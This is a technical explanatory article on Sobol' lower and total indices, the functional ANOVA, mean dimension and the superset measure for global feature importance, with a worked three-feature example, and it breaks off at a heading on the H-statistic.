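# Sobol' indices and superset measures as global feature importance for machine-learning models

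## How the variance of a model's output is divided among its features

A global importance measure gives a feature, or a set of features, one number for how much it matters to a model's output over the whole distribution of inputs, rather than in a single prediction. Sobol' indices and the superset measure are global importance measures based on the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance between the output and its mean. Both split that variance into pieces, one for every set of features, and each adds up a different selection of the pieces. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published his indices in 1990 for mathematical models in general. Engineers and environmental scientists took them up for computer simulations, and machine-learning researchers now apply them to trained models, such as one that predicts a credit score from a borrower's income and age.

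### What the measure asks, and why joint effects make it hard

A trained model is a fixed function f of d features, x1 to xd, so its output varies only when its input does. Defining the variance of the output therefore requires treating the input as a random vector X, with a distribution that sets how often each combination of feature values occurs. The output f(X) then has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the task is to determine how much of σ² each feature or set of features accounts for. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) calls this question "sensitivity" and distinguishes it from "risk", which concerns how much a feature helps the model predict the real target.

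A small model will serve as the running example:

f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

The model's three features are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. Each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

The oldest way to measure how much x1 matters here is to take a derivative. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, calls this local sensitivity because it examines the model at one chosen input. The derivative of f with respect to x1 is 1 + x2 + x2x3. It equals 1 when x2 and x3 are both 0, and 5 when x2 = 2 and x3 = 1. When x2 = −1 and x3 = 0, it equals 0, which would suggest that x1 has no effect. A global measure has to account for all possible inputs, weighted by how often they occur.

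If f were a sum of one-feature functions and the features were independent, the variances of those functions would add up to the variance of f, and each feature could be assigned the variance of its own function. This doesn't work when f contains products of features. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses f = x1 × x2, with independent features, as the example of a feature that contributes jointly with another. If both features have mean 0, averaging f over x2 gives 0 for every value of x1, and the same holds with the features swapped. Neither feature contributes any variance alone, so all of the variance comes from their interaction. In a chemical example from Sobol', the amounts of two elements may each have little effect on a model's output while their joint effect is large, which indicates that compounds containing both elements are responsible for the effect.

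Any importance measure must first separate such a joint effect from the features' individual effects, and then attribute it to one feature or another.

### The functional ANOVA, step by step

This way of dividing variance comes from the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which statisticians developed for crop trials. Owen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Sobol' Indices*, illustrates it with invented potato yields for four varieties under three fertilisers. The mean of the twelve yields is 123.0 kg. Yields under the third fertiliser average 19.4 kg above the mean, and yields of the third variety average 17.6 kg below it. If these two effects just added up, the third variety under the third fertiliser would yield 124.8 kg. It yields 111.9 kg, and the shortfall of 12.9 kg is the interaction between that fertiliser and that variety. Squaring each type of deviation and averaging over the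 table gives 195 for fertiliser, 129 for variety and 81 for interaction, which add up to 405, the variance of the twelve yields.

The functional ANOVA writes a function f of many variables as the sum of a constant, an effect for each single feature, and an interaction effect for each set of two or more features. When the features are independent, these effects are constructed in order from the smallest sets to the largest.

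Start with the overall mean, μ = E[f(X)], where E stands for the average over the input distribution.

Next take one feature. Hold x1 fixed, average the output over all the other features, and subtract the mean:

f_1(x1) = E[f(X) | x1] − μ

The one-feature effect of x1, often called its main effect, is how far the average output moves when x1 takes a particular value.

Then take a pair. Hold x1 and x2 fixed, average over the rest, and subtract everything that the lower terms already cover:

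f_12(x1, x2) = E[f(X) | x1, x2] − f_1(x1) − f_2(x2) − μ

What remains is the part of the average output at (x1, x2) that no sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2 reproduces. Larger sets follow the same rule, which Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, states for any feature set u:

f_u(x_u) = E[f(X) | x_u] − (the sum of f_v over all sets v strictly inside u)

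Here x_u denotes the values of the features in u, and the term for the empty set is the constant μ. When u contains all d features, there is nothing left to average over, so the last term is f minus all the other terms, and the terms sum to f exactly. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent non-recursive formula, in which f_u is a sum of the conditional averages for u and all its subsets, with alternating signs. For a pair of features, this is E[f | x1, x2] − E[f | x1] − E[f | x2] + μ.

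### Why the variances add up

The potato variances added up because the pieces of the table were uncorrelated. The terms of the functional ANOVA are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up too. The proof uses the fact that each term averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever values its other features have.

The effect f_1 averages to zero over x1 because μ has been subtracted. Averaging f_12 over x2 with x1 fixed turns E[f | x1, x2] into E[f | x1] and f_2 into 0, and leaves f_1 and μ unchanged. The result is E[f | x1] − f_1 − μ, which is zero by the definition of f_1. The property follows for larger sets by induction on their size. The first replacement requires independence, because averaging over x2 gives E[f | x1] only if x2 has the same distribution at every value of x1.

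Now take two different sets u and v. Some feature belongs to one of them and not to the other. Average the product f_u f_v over that feature first. One factor does not contain the feature and stays constant; the other averages to zero. The product therefore has mean zero, and the two terms are uncorrelated. When one squares f − μ and takes the average, every cross-product drops out and only the squares survive:

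σ² = the sum of σ²_u over all non-empty sets u, where σ²_u is the variance of f_u

The variance component of u, written σ²_u, is the variance attributable to exactly that set of features. For instance, σ²_12 excludes what x1 or x2 contributes alone and any interaction that involves a third feature.

### The running model worked out

In the running model most of the averages take one line. Given x1, the product x1x2 averages to x1 times the mean of x2, which is 0, and x1x2x3 averages to 0 for the same reason. So E[f | x1] is just x1. The full construction gives:

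| Feature set u | Average of f given the features in u | Term f_u | Variance component σ²_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | (constant) |
| {1} | x1 | x1 | 1 |
| {2} | x2 | x2 | 1 |
| {3} | x3 | x3 | 1 |
| {1,2} | x1 + x2 + x1x2 | x1x2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | x1 + x3 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | x2 + x3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | f | x1x2x3 | 1 |

The variance of x1x2 is the average of x1² times the average of x2², which is 1 × 1 = 1. The same calculation gives x1x2x3 a variance of 1. The five nonzero variance components each equal 1, so the total variance is 5. Single features account for three fifths of it and interactions for two fifths.

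The split is exact, but it does not yet rank the features. If interactions count toward no single feature, the scores leave out two of the five units of variance. If each interaction counts in full toward every one of its members, the scores count x1x2 twice and x1x2x3 three times, and they sum to 8. There are also 2^d − 1 components, which is 7 for three features and more than a million for twenty, so in practice people work with sums of components.

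The share of variance due to interactions differs from function to function. Sobol' analyzed a product of eight one-variable factors, two of which range from 0 to 2 and six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The two strong variables each account for 32.9% of the variance on their own, and their interaction accounts for another 11.0%. The eight one-variable effects together account for about 78%, so a ranking based on them alone would put the right two variables first but leave out a little over a fifth of the variance.

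All of these numbers depend on the input distribution as much as on f. If the mean of x2 in the running model shifts from 0 to 1 and its variance stays the same, x1x2 averages to x1 when only x1 is known. The effect of x1 therefore doubles to 2x1, and its variance component rises from 1 to 4. The triple product averages to x1x3 over x2, which adds an interaction between x1 and x3 with variance 1, although the formula has no x1x3 term. The total variance rises from 5 to 9. For a linear model with an added term β12·x1x2 and independent features, Fumagalli and colleagues give the slope of the main effect of x1 as β1 + β12·μ2, where β1 is the linear coefficient of x1 and μ2 is the mean of x2. The importance of x1 is therefore defined only for a specified population. This matters in practice when people have to guess the distribution. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*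 (2018) treats cases in which the indices change with the assumed distribution but the relative importance of the variables may stay the same.

### From crop trials to machine learning

Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie introduced the tabular analysis of variance in 1923, in a study of how potato varieties respond to manure. Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* extended it from tables to functions, in order to study U-statistics rather than to rank inputs. U-statistics are estimators that average a function over all ways of picking a few observations from a sample, so the observations served as the independent "features". Sobol' reached the same decomposition in a 1969 book on numerical integration by expanding f in orthogonal basis functions and grouping the terms by the set of variables they depend on. Owen describes Hoeffding's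 approach as an analysis and Sobol's as a synthesis.

Sobol' first used the decomposition to measure importance in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), a Russian paper that appeared in English in 1993. He proved the decomposition theorem and proposed a Monte Carlo (random sampling) algorithm for estimating a function's sensitivity to any group of variables. In 2001, he called the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm, which needs only values of f, to be the breakthrough. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, added a "total effect" index, which combines an input's own effect with every interaction it takes part in.

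These authors wrote for people who use simulators. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, took shape in the 1970s and 1980s as computers became widely available for modelling. Owen lists typical uses, such as modelling the electrical properties of a semiconductor, the lift and drag of a wing, or the climate. The model is usually available only as code, not as a formula, and the code is often slow. A trained neural network fits that description well enough that one might have expected machine learning to adopt these methods quickly.

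Machine learning was slow to take up sensitivity analysis. The field "evolved largely independent" of it, according to *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), whose examples are mostly of rediscovery. Jerome Friedman's partial dependence (2001), a standard plot of a model's average output against one feature, uses the same lower-dimensional averages as the functional ANOVA. Giles Hooker applied the functional ANOVA itself to black-box models in 2004, and many who use it today do not know where it came from. This is probably partly because the literature on sensitivity analysis is scattered across hydrology, nuclear safety, economics and other fields. Even there, global methods are less common than local ones, which still dominate in practically all disciplines, according to *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024).

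The technical obstacle to using this decomposition in machine learning was that it requires independent inputs. An engineer who studies a simulator chooses the input distribution and can make the inputs independent. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) observes that analysts often did so for simplicity, for lack of information or out of expediency. A machine-learning model, however, is trained on correlated features, such as income and education. The proof above then fails at its first step, and the variances of the terms no longer add up to σ². Scholbeck and colleagues also point out that drawing correlated features independently produces combinations that were absent from the training data, where the model's output reflects nothing real.

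*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) still lists Sobol' indices among the methods that require independent inputs. Interest among machine-learning researchers has nonetheless grown, as *GRANITE* (2026) notes. The theory has also advanced. Charles Stone had worked out a version of the decomposition for dependent inputs by 1994, but it took until 2026 for Ferrere and colleagues to explicitly describe the function spaces that contain its terms for continuous features with a bounded density.

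## The lower and total Sobol' indices of a feature set

Sobol' indices add up the variance components of the functional ANOVA in two ways. Suppose again that the features are independent. For any feature set u, define

L_u = the sum of σ²_v over all non-empty sets v contained in u

T_u = the sum of σ²_v over all sets v that share at least one feature with u

L_u is the lower Sobol' index of u, and T_u is its total Sobol' index. The only difference is that T_u includes interactions between features in u and features outside it. With four features and u = {1,2}, the lower index sums three components, those of {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The total index sums twelve, which is all fifteen components except those of {3}, {4} and {3,4}.

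In the running model, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, five components equal 1 and the other two equal 0, so each index is a matter of counting:

| Feature set u | Lower index L_u | Total index T_u | L_u / σ² | T_u / σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {2} | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {3} | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
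| {1,2,3} | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The lower indices of the three single features are equal. The total index of x3 is smaller than those of the other two, because x3 takes part in one interaction and they each take part in two.

### Names and scaling

Each index has several names. Owen calls them lower and upper. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) call the same two sums closed and total in *Variable importance without impossible data*. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which scores the decisions that go into a data analysis, also uses closed and total for groups. For a single feature, the lower index is usually called the first-order index.

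The phrase "Sobol' index of u" is used less consistently. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (Huang and Joseph, 2024) uses it for the component σ²_u divided by the variance. Hart and Gremaud's *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* drops the word "total" partway through and uses "Sobol' index" for the total index. Sobol' distinguished the component from the lower index only by a pair of brackets. His S_12 is the interaction of x1 and x2 alone, while S_(1,2) equals S_1 + S_2 + S_12. In the running model, "the Sobol' index of {1,2}" could therefore mean the component (0.2), the lower index (0.6) or the total index (0.8), depending on the author. A "second-order index" is normally the component of a pair, as in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), and excludes the effect of either feature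 alone.

Authors also differ on whom to credit. Owen attributed both indices to Sobol' in 2012, but Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, credit Homma and Saltelli with the first use of the total index.

Most authors divide both indices by σ², which puts them between 0 and 1. Hoyt and Owen compare the result to R², the share of variance that a regression explains. The division also removes the units, so a feature can have an index of 0.9 in a model whose output hardly varies. Owen mostly uses the undivided indices, partly because σ² is easier to estimate than they are and partly because some questions have to be answered in the units of the output.

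### The indices as conditional variances

Both indices can also be defined without the functional ANOVA. The definition of f_u in the previous section subtracts the terms of all smaller sets from the average output given x_u. Moving those terms to the other side gives

E[f(X) | x_u] = the sum of f_v over all sets v contained in u, including the constant μ

The terms on the right are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances:

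L_u = Var(E[f(X) | x_u])

To compute the lower index, one fixes the features in u, averages the output over all the others, and measures how much that average varies with x_u.

For the total index, write −u for the features outside u. Every non-empty feature set either lies entirely within −u or contains at least one feature of u, and it cannot do both. L_−u adds up the components of the sets within −u, and T_u adds up the rest. Together they account for the whole variance:

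T_u + L_−u = σ²

In the running model, the total index of {1,2} is 4 and the lower index of {3} is 1, which add up to 5. The law of total variance, a general result in probability, splits σ² in the same place:

σ² = Var(E[f(X) | x_−u]) + E[Var(f(X) | x_−u)]

The first term on the right is L_−u, so the second must be the total index:

T_u = E[Var(f(X) | x_−u)]

This formula holds every feature outside u fixed, takes the variance that x_u still produces, and averages that variance over the fixed values. With x2 and x3 fixed, for example, the running model is a straight line in x1 with slope 1 + x2 + x2x3. Since x1 has variance 1, the output's variance is the slope squared. This averages to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the table.

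The lower index can never exceed the total index. Any non-empty set contained in u shares a feature with u, so every component in L_u also appears in T_u, and no component is negative. Hence

0 ≤ L_u ≤ T_u ≤ σ²

The gap T_u − L_u is the variance of all interactions between features in u and the remaining features. It is zero exactly when f is a function of x_u plus a function of x_−u. For {1,2} in the running model, the gap is 1, which comes from x1x2x3. The inequality L_u ≤ T_u relies on the features being independent and can fail when they are correlated.

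The lower indices of all the sets contain the same information as the variance components, because one can recover any component by adding and subtracting lower indices. For a pair, σ²_12 = L_12 − L_1 − L_2, which gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 in the running model. For all three features, the formula is L_123 − L_12 − L_13 − L_23 + L_1 + L_2 + L_3, which gives 5 − 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) concentrates on closed indices because the total and higher-order indices follow from them.

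### The indices as prediction errors

The conditional variances have a second reading, in terms of how well one could imitate the model with only some of its features. Suppose someone has to predict f(X) from x_u alone, using any function g, and pays the average squared error. That error splits into two parts:

E[(f(X) − g(x_u))²] = E[Var(f(X) | x_u)] + E[(E[f(X) | x_u] − g(x_u))²]

The choice of g affects only the second part, which is zero when g is the conditional average E[f(X) | x_u]. The best predictor therefore has an error of E[Var(f(X) | x_u)], which equals σ² − L_u. Without any features, the best prediction is the mean μ, which has an error of σ². The lower index L_u is the difference between these two errors, which is the variance that the best predictor based on u explains. Cho and Joseph (2026) state both indices in this form in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional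 Inclusive Marginal Effects*.

If the predictor can use every feature except those in u, then by the same argument its smallest possible error is E[Var(f(X) | x_−u)], which is the total index of u. Hart and Gremaud proved that T_u/σ² is the relative squared error of the best approximation that doesn't use x_u. Huang and Joseph stated this in terms of R². The model predicts its own output with an R² of 1, and the best predictor without u has an R² that is lower by T_u/σ².

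In the running model, the best predictor without x3 is x1 + x2 + x1x2. Its error is x3 + x1x2x3, whose mean square is 2, the total index of x3. The best predictor that uses only x3 is x3 itself, which accounts for 1 of the 5 units of variance.

These predictors all approximate the model's output, not the real outcome the model was trained on. A feature can therefore have a large total index even if the model would be more accurate without it.

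### What large and small values show

A large lower index shows that u is important, since x_u alone can predict much of the output. A small total index shows that u is unimportant, since the other features can predict nearly all of it. Both Owen and Mase et al. use the indices this way. If T_u = 0, the model does not depend on x_u, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero.

The opposite values, a lower index of 0 and a total index of 1, are much less informative. If f = x1x2 and the features are independent standard normals, neither feature contributes any variance alone, so each has a lower index of 0. All of the variance, which is 1, comes from their interaction, so each has a total index of 1. An analyst who discarded every feature with a lower index near 0 would discard both and be left with a constant model. A lower index of 0 shows only that the feature has no effect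 when averaged over the other features.

A large total index also needs careful interpretation. In the same example, T_1 equals the full variance, although x1 alone is useless as a predictor. The value of T_1 means that accurate prediction requires x1 even when x2 is known, which is a weaker claim than that x1 determines the output.

The two indices also behave differently when features form groups. The lower index of a set is at least the sum of its members' lower indices, because it also includes the interactions among them. For x1x2, each feature has a lower index of 0 and the pair has 1, so a group can have a large lower index even when its members' lower indices are small. The total index of a set is at least the largest of its members' total indices and at most their sum, because the sum counts some interactions more than once. If that sum is small, the group's total index is small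 too. Hart and Gremaud conclude that with independent features, computing the total indices of single features is typically enough.

Owen reports such indices for a simplified model of river flooding with eight inputs, estimated from 100,000 runs. For the model's cost output, in euros, the total indices divided by σ² are 0.48 for the river's maximal annual flow, 0.25 for the riverbed's roughness coefficient, 0.23 for the downstream water level and 0.17 for the height of the dyke. They are only 0.00019 for the width of the river and less than a millionth for the length of the stretch. Leaving both width and length out of a predictor would therefore lose at most about 0.02% of the variance. First-order indices, however small, could not have justified leaving them out.

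Owen also interprets the indices in terms of control: whoever controls x_u controls L_u of the variance, and the most damage an adversary could do by controlling x_u is T_u. This helps in remembering the indices, but both are averages and do not bound what happens at a particular value. In the running model, fixing x1 reduces the variance from 5 to 4 on average. Fixing it at 0 leaves x2 + x3, with variance 2. Fixing it at 3 leaves 3 + 4x2 + x3 + 3x2x3, with variance 16 + 1 + 9 = 26, so the output is far less certain than before x1 was known.

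### Dropping features in practice

The total index T_u is the error of the best predictor without u, which requires averaging over x_u for every setting of the other features. Hart and Gremaud note that this takes a lot of computation, and that people commonly freeze the unwanted features at fixed values instead. Freezing them gives another predictor without u, so its error is at least T_u and can be considerably larger.

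Freezing x3 at a value c in the running model gives an error of (x3 − c)(1 + x1x2), with a mean square of 2(1 + c²). At c = 0 this equals 2, the total index. At c = 2 it equals 10, twice the variance of the model, so predicting the model's mean would be better. The mean of a feature is not always the best value at which to freeze it. For f = x1², with x1 standard normal, the best constant prediction is 1, with a mean squared error of 2. Freezing x1 at its mean of 0 gives a prediction of 0 and a mean squared error of 3.

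Sobol' showed that freezing is nonetheless fairly safe when the total index is small. If one draws the frozen values at random from the distribution of x_u, the squared error of freezing averages 2T_u. The error is never below T_u, so its excess over T_u is non-negative and averages T_u. A non-negative quantity can reach twice its average at most half of the time, so the error stays below 3T_u with probability at least one half. For x3 in the running model, the condition is 1 + c² < 3, which holds for about 84% of draws. If T_u is 1% of the variance, at least half of random choices give an error below 3% of the variance, and one can check the error of a particular choice by running the model.

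A third option is to train a new model to imitate f without the features in u. Hart and Gremaud point out that T_u is also a lower bound on this model's squared error, whatever kind of model it is.

### Double counting and the mean dimension

The first-order indices of all d features add up the components of single features and nothing else, so their sum is at most σ². The total indices of all the features include every interaction, and they include it once for each of its members. Their sum is therefore at least σ²:

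L_1 + ... + L_d ≤ σ² ≤ T_1 + ... + T_d

In the running model, the sums are 3 and 8, and the variance is 5. Both inequalities become equalities exactly when the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one-feature functions. When the model has interactions, neither list of indices divides the variance among the features. The Shapley effects are designed to do that.

Because the first-order indices sum to at most σ², no more than four features can each have a first-order index above 0.2σ². Any number of features can have a total index that large. For example, in a product of ten independent features with mean 0, every feature has a total index of σ².

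The extent of the double counting is itself a useful measure. In the sum of the total indices, the component σ²_u appears once for each feature in u, or |u| times, where |u| is the number of features in the set. So

T_1 + ... + T_d = the sum of |u|σ²_u over all non-empty sets u

Dividing either side by σ² gives the mean dimension of f, which is the average size of the feature sets in the functional ANOVA, weighted by the variance each set contributes. Liu and Owen (2006) gave the identity in *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, where they studied the mean dimension as a measure of how hard a function is to integrate numerically. The definition of the mean dimension involves 2^d − 1 components, but the identity lets us compute it from only d total indices and the variance.

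The mean dimension lies between 1, for an additive function, and d, for a function that consists entirely of an interaction among all d features. It is 8/5 = 1.6 for the running model and 2 for the pure interaction x1x2. Hoyt and Owen give a formula for the mean dimension of any product of one-feature functions, which yields about 1.24 for the eight-factor product that Sobol' analyzed. In the flood model, the total indices divided by the variance add up to about 1.18 for the cost and about 1.00 for the overflow at the dyke, the height from which the model computes the cost. The overflow is thus very nearly additive in the eight inputs, and most of the interaction in the cost arises when the model converts the overflow into a cost.

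A mean dimension near 1 also limits how much interactions can matter. If the mean dimension is 1 + ε, subtracting σ² from both sides of the identity shows that the sum of (|u| − 1)σ²_u equals εσ². Interactions among exactly k features have a weight of k − 1 in this sum, so they account for at most ε/(k − 1) of the variance. In the running model ε is 0.6, so three-way interactions can account for at most 30% of the variance; they actually account for 20%. All interactions together account for at most ε of the variance. The best additive approximation to f keeps μ and the one-feature effects and drops the interactions, so its relative squared error is also at most ε. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023) accordingly treats a function with a mean dimension close to 1 as nearly additive.

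This bound is most useful when there are too many interactions to examine. Owen's slides include a function of 500 variables, 1/(1 + x1/1! + x2/2! + ... + x500/500!), which has 2^500 − 1 variance components. Fifty estimates of its mean dimension averaged 1.0052, with an uncertainty range of 1.0036 to 1.0068, so its interactions together account for less than 1% of the variance.

An older summary, the effective dimension, is the smallest size s such that sets of up to s features account for 99% of the variance. For the running model it is 3. Owen prefers the mean dimension because it is much easier to estimate and can distinguish functions that have the same effective dimension. For example, two functions with an effective dimension of 2 can have mean dimensions of 1.03 and 1.05. Neither of these numbers identifies which features interact, and the total indices don't either. For example, the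 running model would still have total indices of 3, 3 and 2 if it had no three-way interaction and its pairwise interactions had variances of 1.5 for {1,2} and 0.5 each for {1,3} and {2,3}.

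## The superset measure and the importance of interactions

The superset measure identifies which features interact with each other. For a feature set u, it adds up the variance components of all the sets that contain the whole of u:

Υ²_u = the sum of σ²_v over all sets v that contain every feature in u

In the running model, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the pair {1,2} and the set of all three features both contain x1 and x2. Each has a variance component of 1, so the superset measure of {1,2} is 2. For {1,3} and {2,3} it is 1, which comes entirely from x1x2x3. The variant at the end of the previous section has the same total indices but no three-way interaction. Its superset measures are 1.5 for {1,2}, 0.5 for {1,3} and {2,3}, and 0 for the set of all three, so the measure distinguishes the two models.

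Giles Hooker used this sum in *Discovering additive structure in black box functions* (2004) to measure what a trained model would lose if one removed every interaction involving a given set of features. Liu and Owen defined it as superset importance in 2006.

### Containing all of a set or touching any of it

The table compares the superset measure with the three other quantities defined so far.

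| Feature set u | Component σ²_u | Superset measure Υ²_u | Lower index L_u | Total index T_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {2} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {3} | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

For a single feature, the superset measure equals the total index. A set contains all of {1} exactly when it shares a feature with {1}, so both measures sum over the same sets. With two or more features, the total index sums over more sets. For example, the total index of {1,2} includes the main effects of x1 and x2 because {1} and {2} each share a feature with {1,2}, but the superset measure excludes them because neither set contains both features.

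Every set that contains u also touches u, and u contains itself, so

σ²_u ≤ Υ²_u ≤ T_u

The lower index has no fixed place in this order: it is below the superset measure for {1} and above it for {1,2}.

The choice between "all" and "any" matters most when one feature dominates. Fumagalli and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The passenger's sex had by far the largest effect, so the joint effects of the pairs that included sex all looked similar. The interaction effects were more informative, because they highlighted sex with ticket class and sex with port of embarkation.

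For a pair, the superset measure is the overlap between two total indices. T_1 + T_2 counts every set that contains both features twice, and T_12 counts it once, so

Υ²_12 = T_1 + T_2 − T_12

In the running model this gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

### Interactions with the other features held fixed

The component σ²_12 and the superset measure Υ²_12 both measure how strongly x1 and x2 interact, but they treat the third feature differently. Suppose x3 is fixed at a value c. The running model becomes

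x1 + x2 + c + (1 + c)x1x2

The interaction between x1 and x2 now has variance (1 + c)². Its average over the standard normal distribution of c is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the superset measure. Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt showed in *Total Interaction Index* that the superset measure of any pair is the variance of the interaction that remains when all the other features are fixed, averaged over the fixed values.

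The component reverses these steps by averaging the interaction over x3 before taking the variance. The coefficient 1 + c averages to 1, so the component is 1. When x2 is fixed at c, the interaction between x1 and x3 is c·x1x3. Its coefficient is positive for half of the values of x2 and negative for the other half, and averages to 0. The component σ²_13 is therefore 0, although x1 and x3 interact at every value of x2 except 0. The superset measure is the average of c², which is 1. An analyst who wants to know whether two features ever interact needs the superset measure, because interactions of opposite sign cannot cancel in it.

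### What a value of zero means

If Υ²_u is zero, every functional ANOVA term that involves all of u has zero variance. Since these terms also have mean zero, they vanish, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. Each remaining term lacks at least one member of u. One can assign each term to a member that it lacks and add up the terms assigned to each, which gives

f = the sum of g_j over all features j in u, where g_j does not depend on x_j

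The superset measure of u is zero exactly when f is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one variable in u. For the pair {x1, x2}, this means f is a function without x1 plus a function without x2. Any such sum has a superset measure of zero because a function that does not depend on x_j has no functional ANOVA terms that involve x_j, so no term of the sum contains all of u.

A zero does not make the features themselves unimportant, and it does not rule out interactions with others. In x1x3 + x2x3 both x1 and x2 interact with x3, but {1,2} has a superset measure of 0. The Ishigami function, a standard test case in sensitivity analysis, shows the same separation:

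f = sin(x1) + 7 sin²(x2) + 0.1·x3⁴·sin(x1)

*Plots for XAI* (Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt, 2025) reports that, for independent features uniform between −π and π, the function's superset measure is 3.375 for {1,3} and 0 for the other two pairs. The function is therefore the sum of a part that depends only on x2 and a part that depends on x1 and x3. The component of x3 alone is 0, so x3 matters only through its interaction with x1.

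Υ²_u is also the smallest mean squared error possible when approximating f by a sum of functions that each omit at least one variable in u. The best such approximation keeps every term of f except those that contain all of u. For {1,2} in the running model, it is x1 + x2 + x3, and its error, x1x2 + x1x2x3, has a mean square of 2, or 40% of the variance. The total index of {1,2}, which is 4, is the smallest mean squared error possible when the approximation cannot use x1 or x2 at all.

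### Searching for additive structure

Adding a feature to u can only lower the superset measure. If w contains u, every set that contains w also contains u, so the sum for w has no components that the sum for u lacks:

Υ²_w ≤ Υ²_u whenever w contains u

If a pair has a superset measure of zero, so does every larger set that contains it. This is not true of the variance component. In the running model, σ²_13 is 0 but σ²_123 is 1, so a search that discarded {1,3} and all its supersets because of its zero component would miss the three-way interaction.

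We can therefore find a model's additive structure without examining all 2^d − 1 components, one for each non-empty feature set. A model with ten features has 1,023 of them.

1. Compute the measure for each of the ten features, and drop any feature with a value of zero. Suppose all ten remain.
2. Compute it for the 45 pairs. Suppose only {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {4,5} have positive values.
3. Of the 120 sets of three features, only {1,2,3} has no pair with a value of zero, so it is the only one left to check.
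4. Every set of four or more features contains a zero pair, so the search is over.

The search has computed 56 values. If the value for {1,2,3} is also zero, the model consists of one-feature effects and four pairwise interactions. The third step is necessary even though all three pairs have positive values, because x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 also has positive values for all three pairs but has no three-way interaction.

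Hooker aimed to find the smallest collection of functional ANOVA terms that accounts for a chosen share of the variance. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes two versions of his search. The breadth-first version assumes that interactions among more features are more likely to be absent, and the depth-first version assumes that only a few features matter. With many features, one can stop the breadth-first search at a given interaction size. If the terms found by then account for less than the chosen share of the variance, interactions among more features may be present. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) also screens out interactions before fitting a functional ANOVA model that imitates a black-box model.

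In practice few values are exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold below which to drop pairs. The measure bounds how much variance that choice removes. Dropping a pair u and every larger set that contains it removes exactly Υ²_u of the variance. Dropping several pairs this way removes at most the sum of their superset measures, and less if some of the removed sets contain more than one of the pairs. In the running model, {1,3} and {2,3} each have a measure of 1, but dropping both removes only the x1x2x3 term, so the variance falls by 1 rather than 2.

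### Screening pairs with the total interaction index

Much of the benefit of such a search comes from the pairs alone, and twenty features form only 190 pairs. Fruth and colleagues call the superset measure of a pair the total interaction index, by analogy with the total index of a feature, which screens out features that do not matter. The total interaction index screens out pairs that do not appear together in interactions of any size.

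They draw the results as a FANOVA graph, in which each feature is a point and the thickness of the line between two points shows their total interaction index. After removing the thinnest lines, they look for cliques, groups of points that are all connected to one another. If a functional ANOVA term is nonzero, every pair of its features has a positive index, so its features all lie in one clique. The model is therefore a sum of functions, one for each clique that is not part of a larger one. For the Ishigami function, the graph has a line between x1 and x3 and no line to x2. In the running model, all three points are connected to one another, so the graph does not simplify the model.

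Fruth and colleagues applied the method to a computer simulation of sheet-metal forming. The five inputs were three material parameters, the friction and the force that holds the metal sheet in place, and the output was the minimal thickness strain. After they removed the weak lines from the graph, the model split into a joint function of the first, fourth and fifth inputs and separate functions of the second and third. They built this structure into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output from a limited number of runs, and its typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) fell by 30%. Such a split also simplifies optimization, because one can minimize each block separately if the blocks have no features in common.

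These estimates need many model evaluations. *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening* (Roustant, Fruth and colleagues, 2014) therefore proposes measures based on second derivatives, which give an upper bound on the total interaction index. The derivative of the running model with respect to x1 and then x2 is 1 + x3. Its mean square is 2, so the bound is exact for this model.

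### Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic

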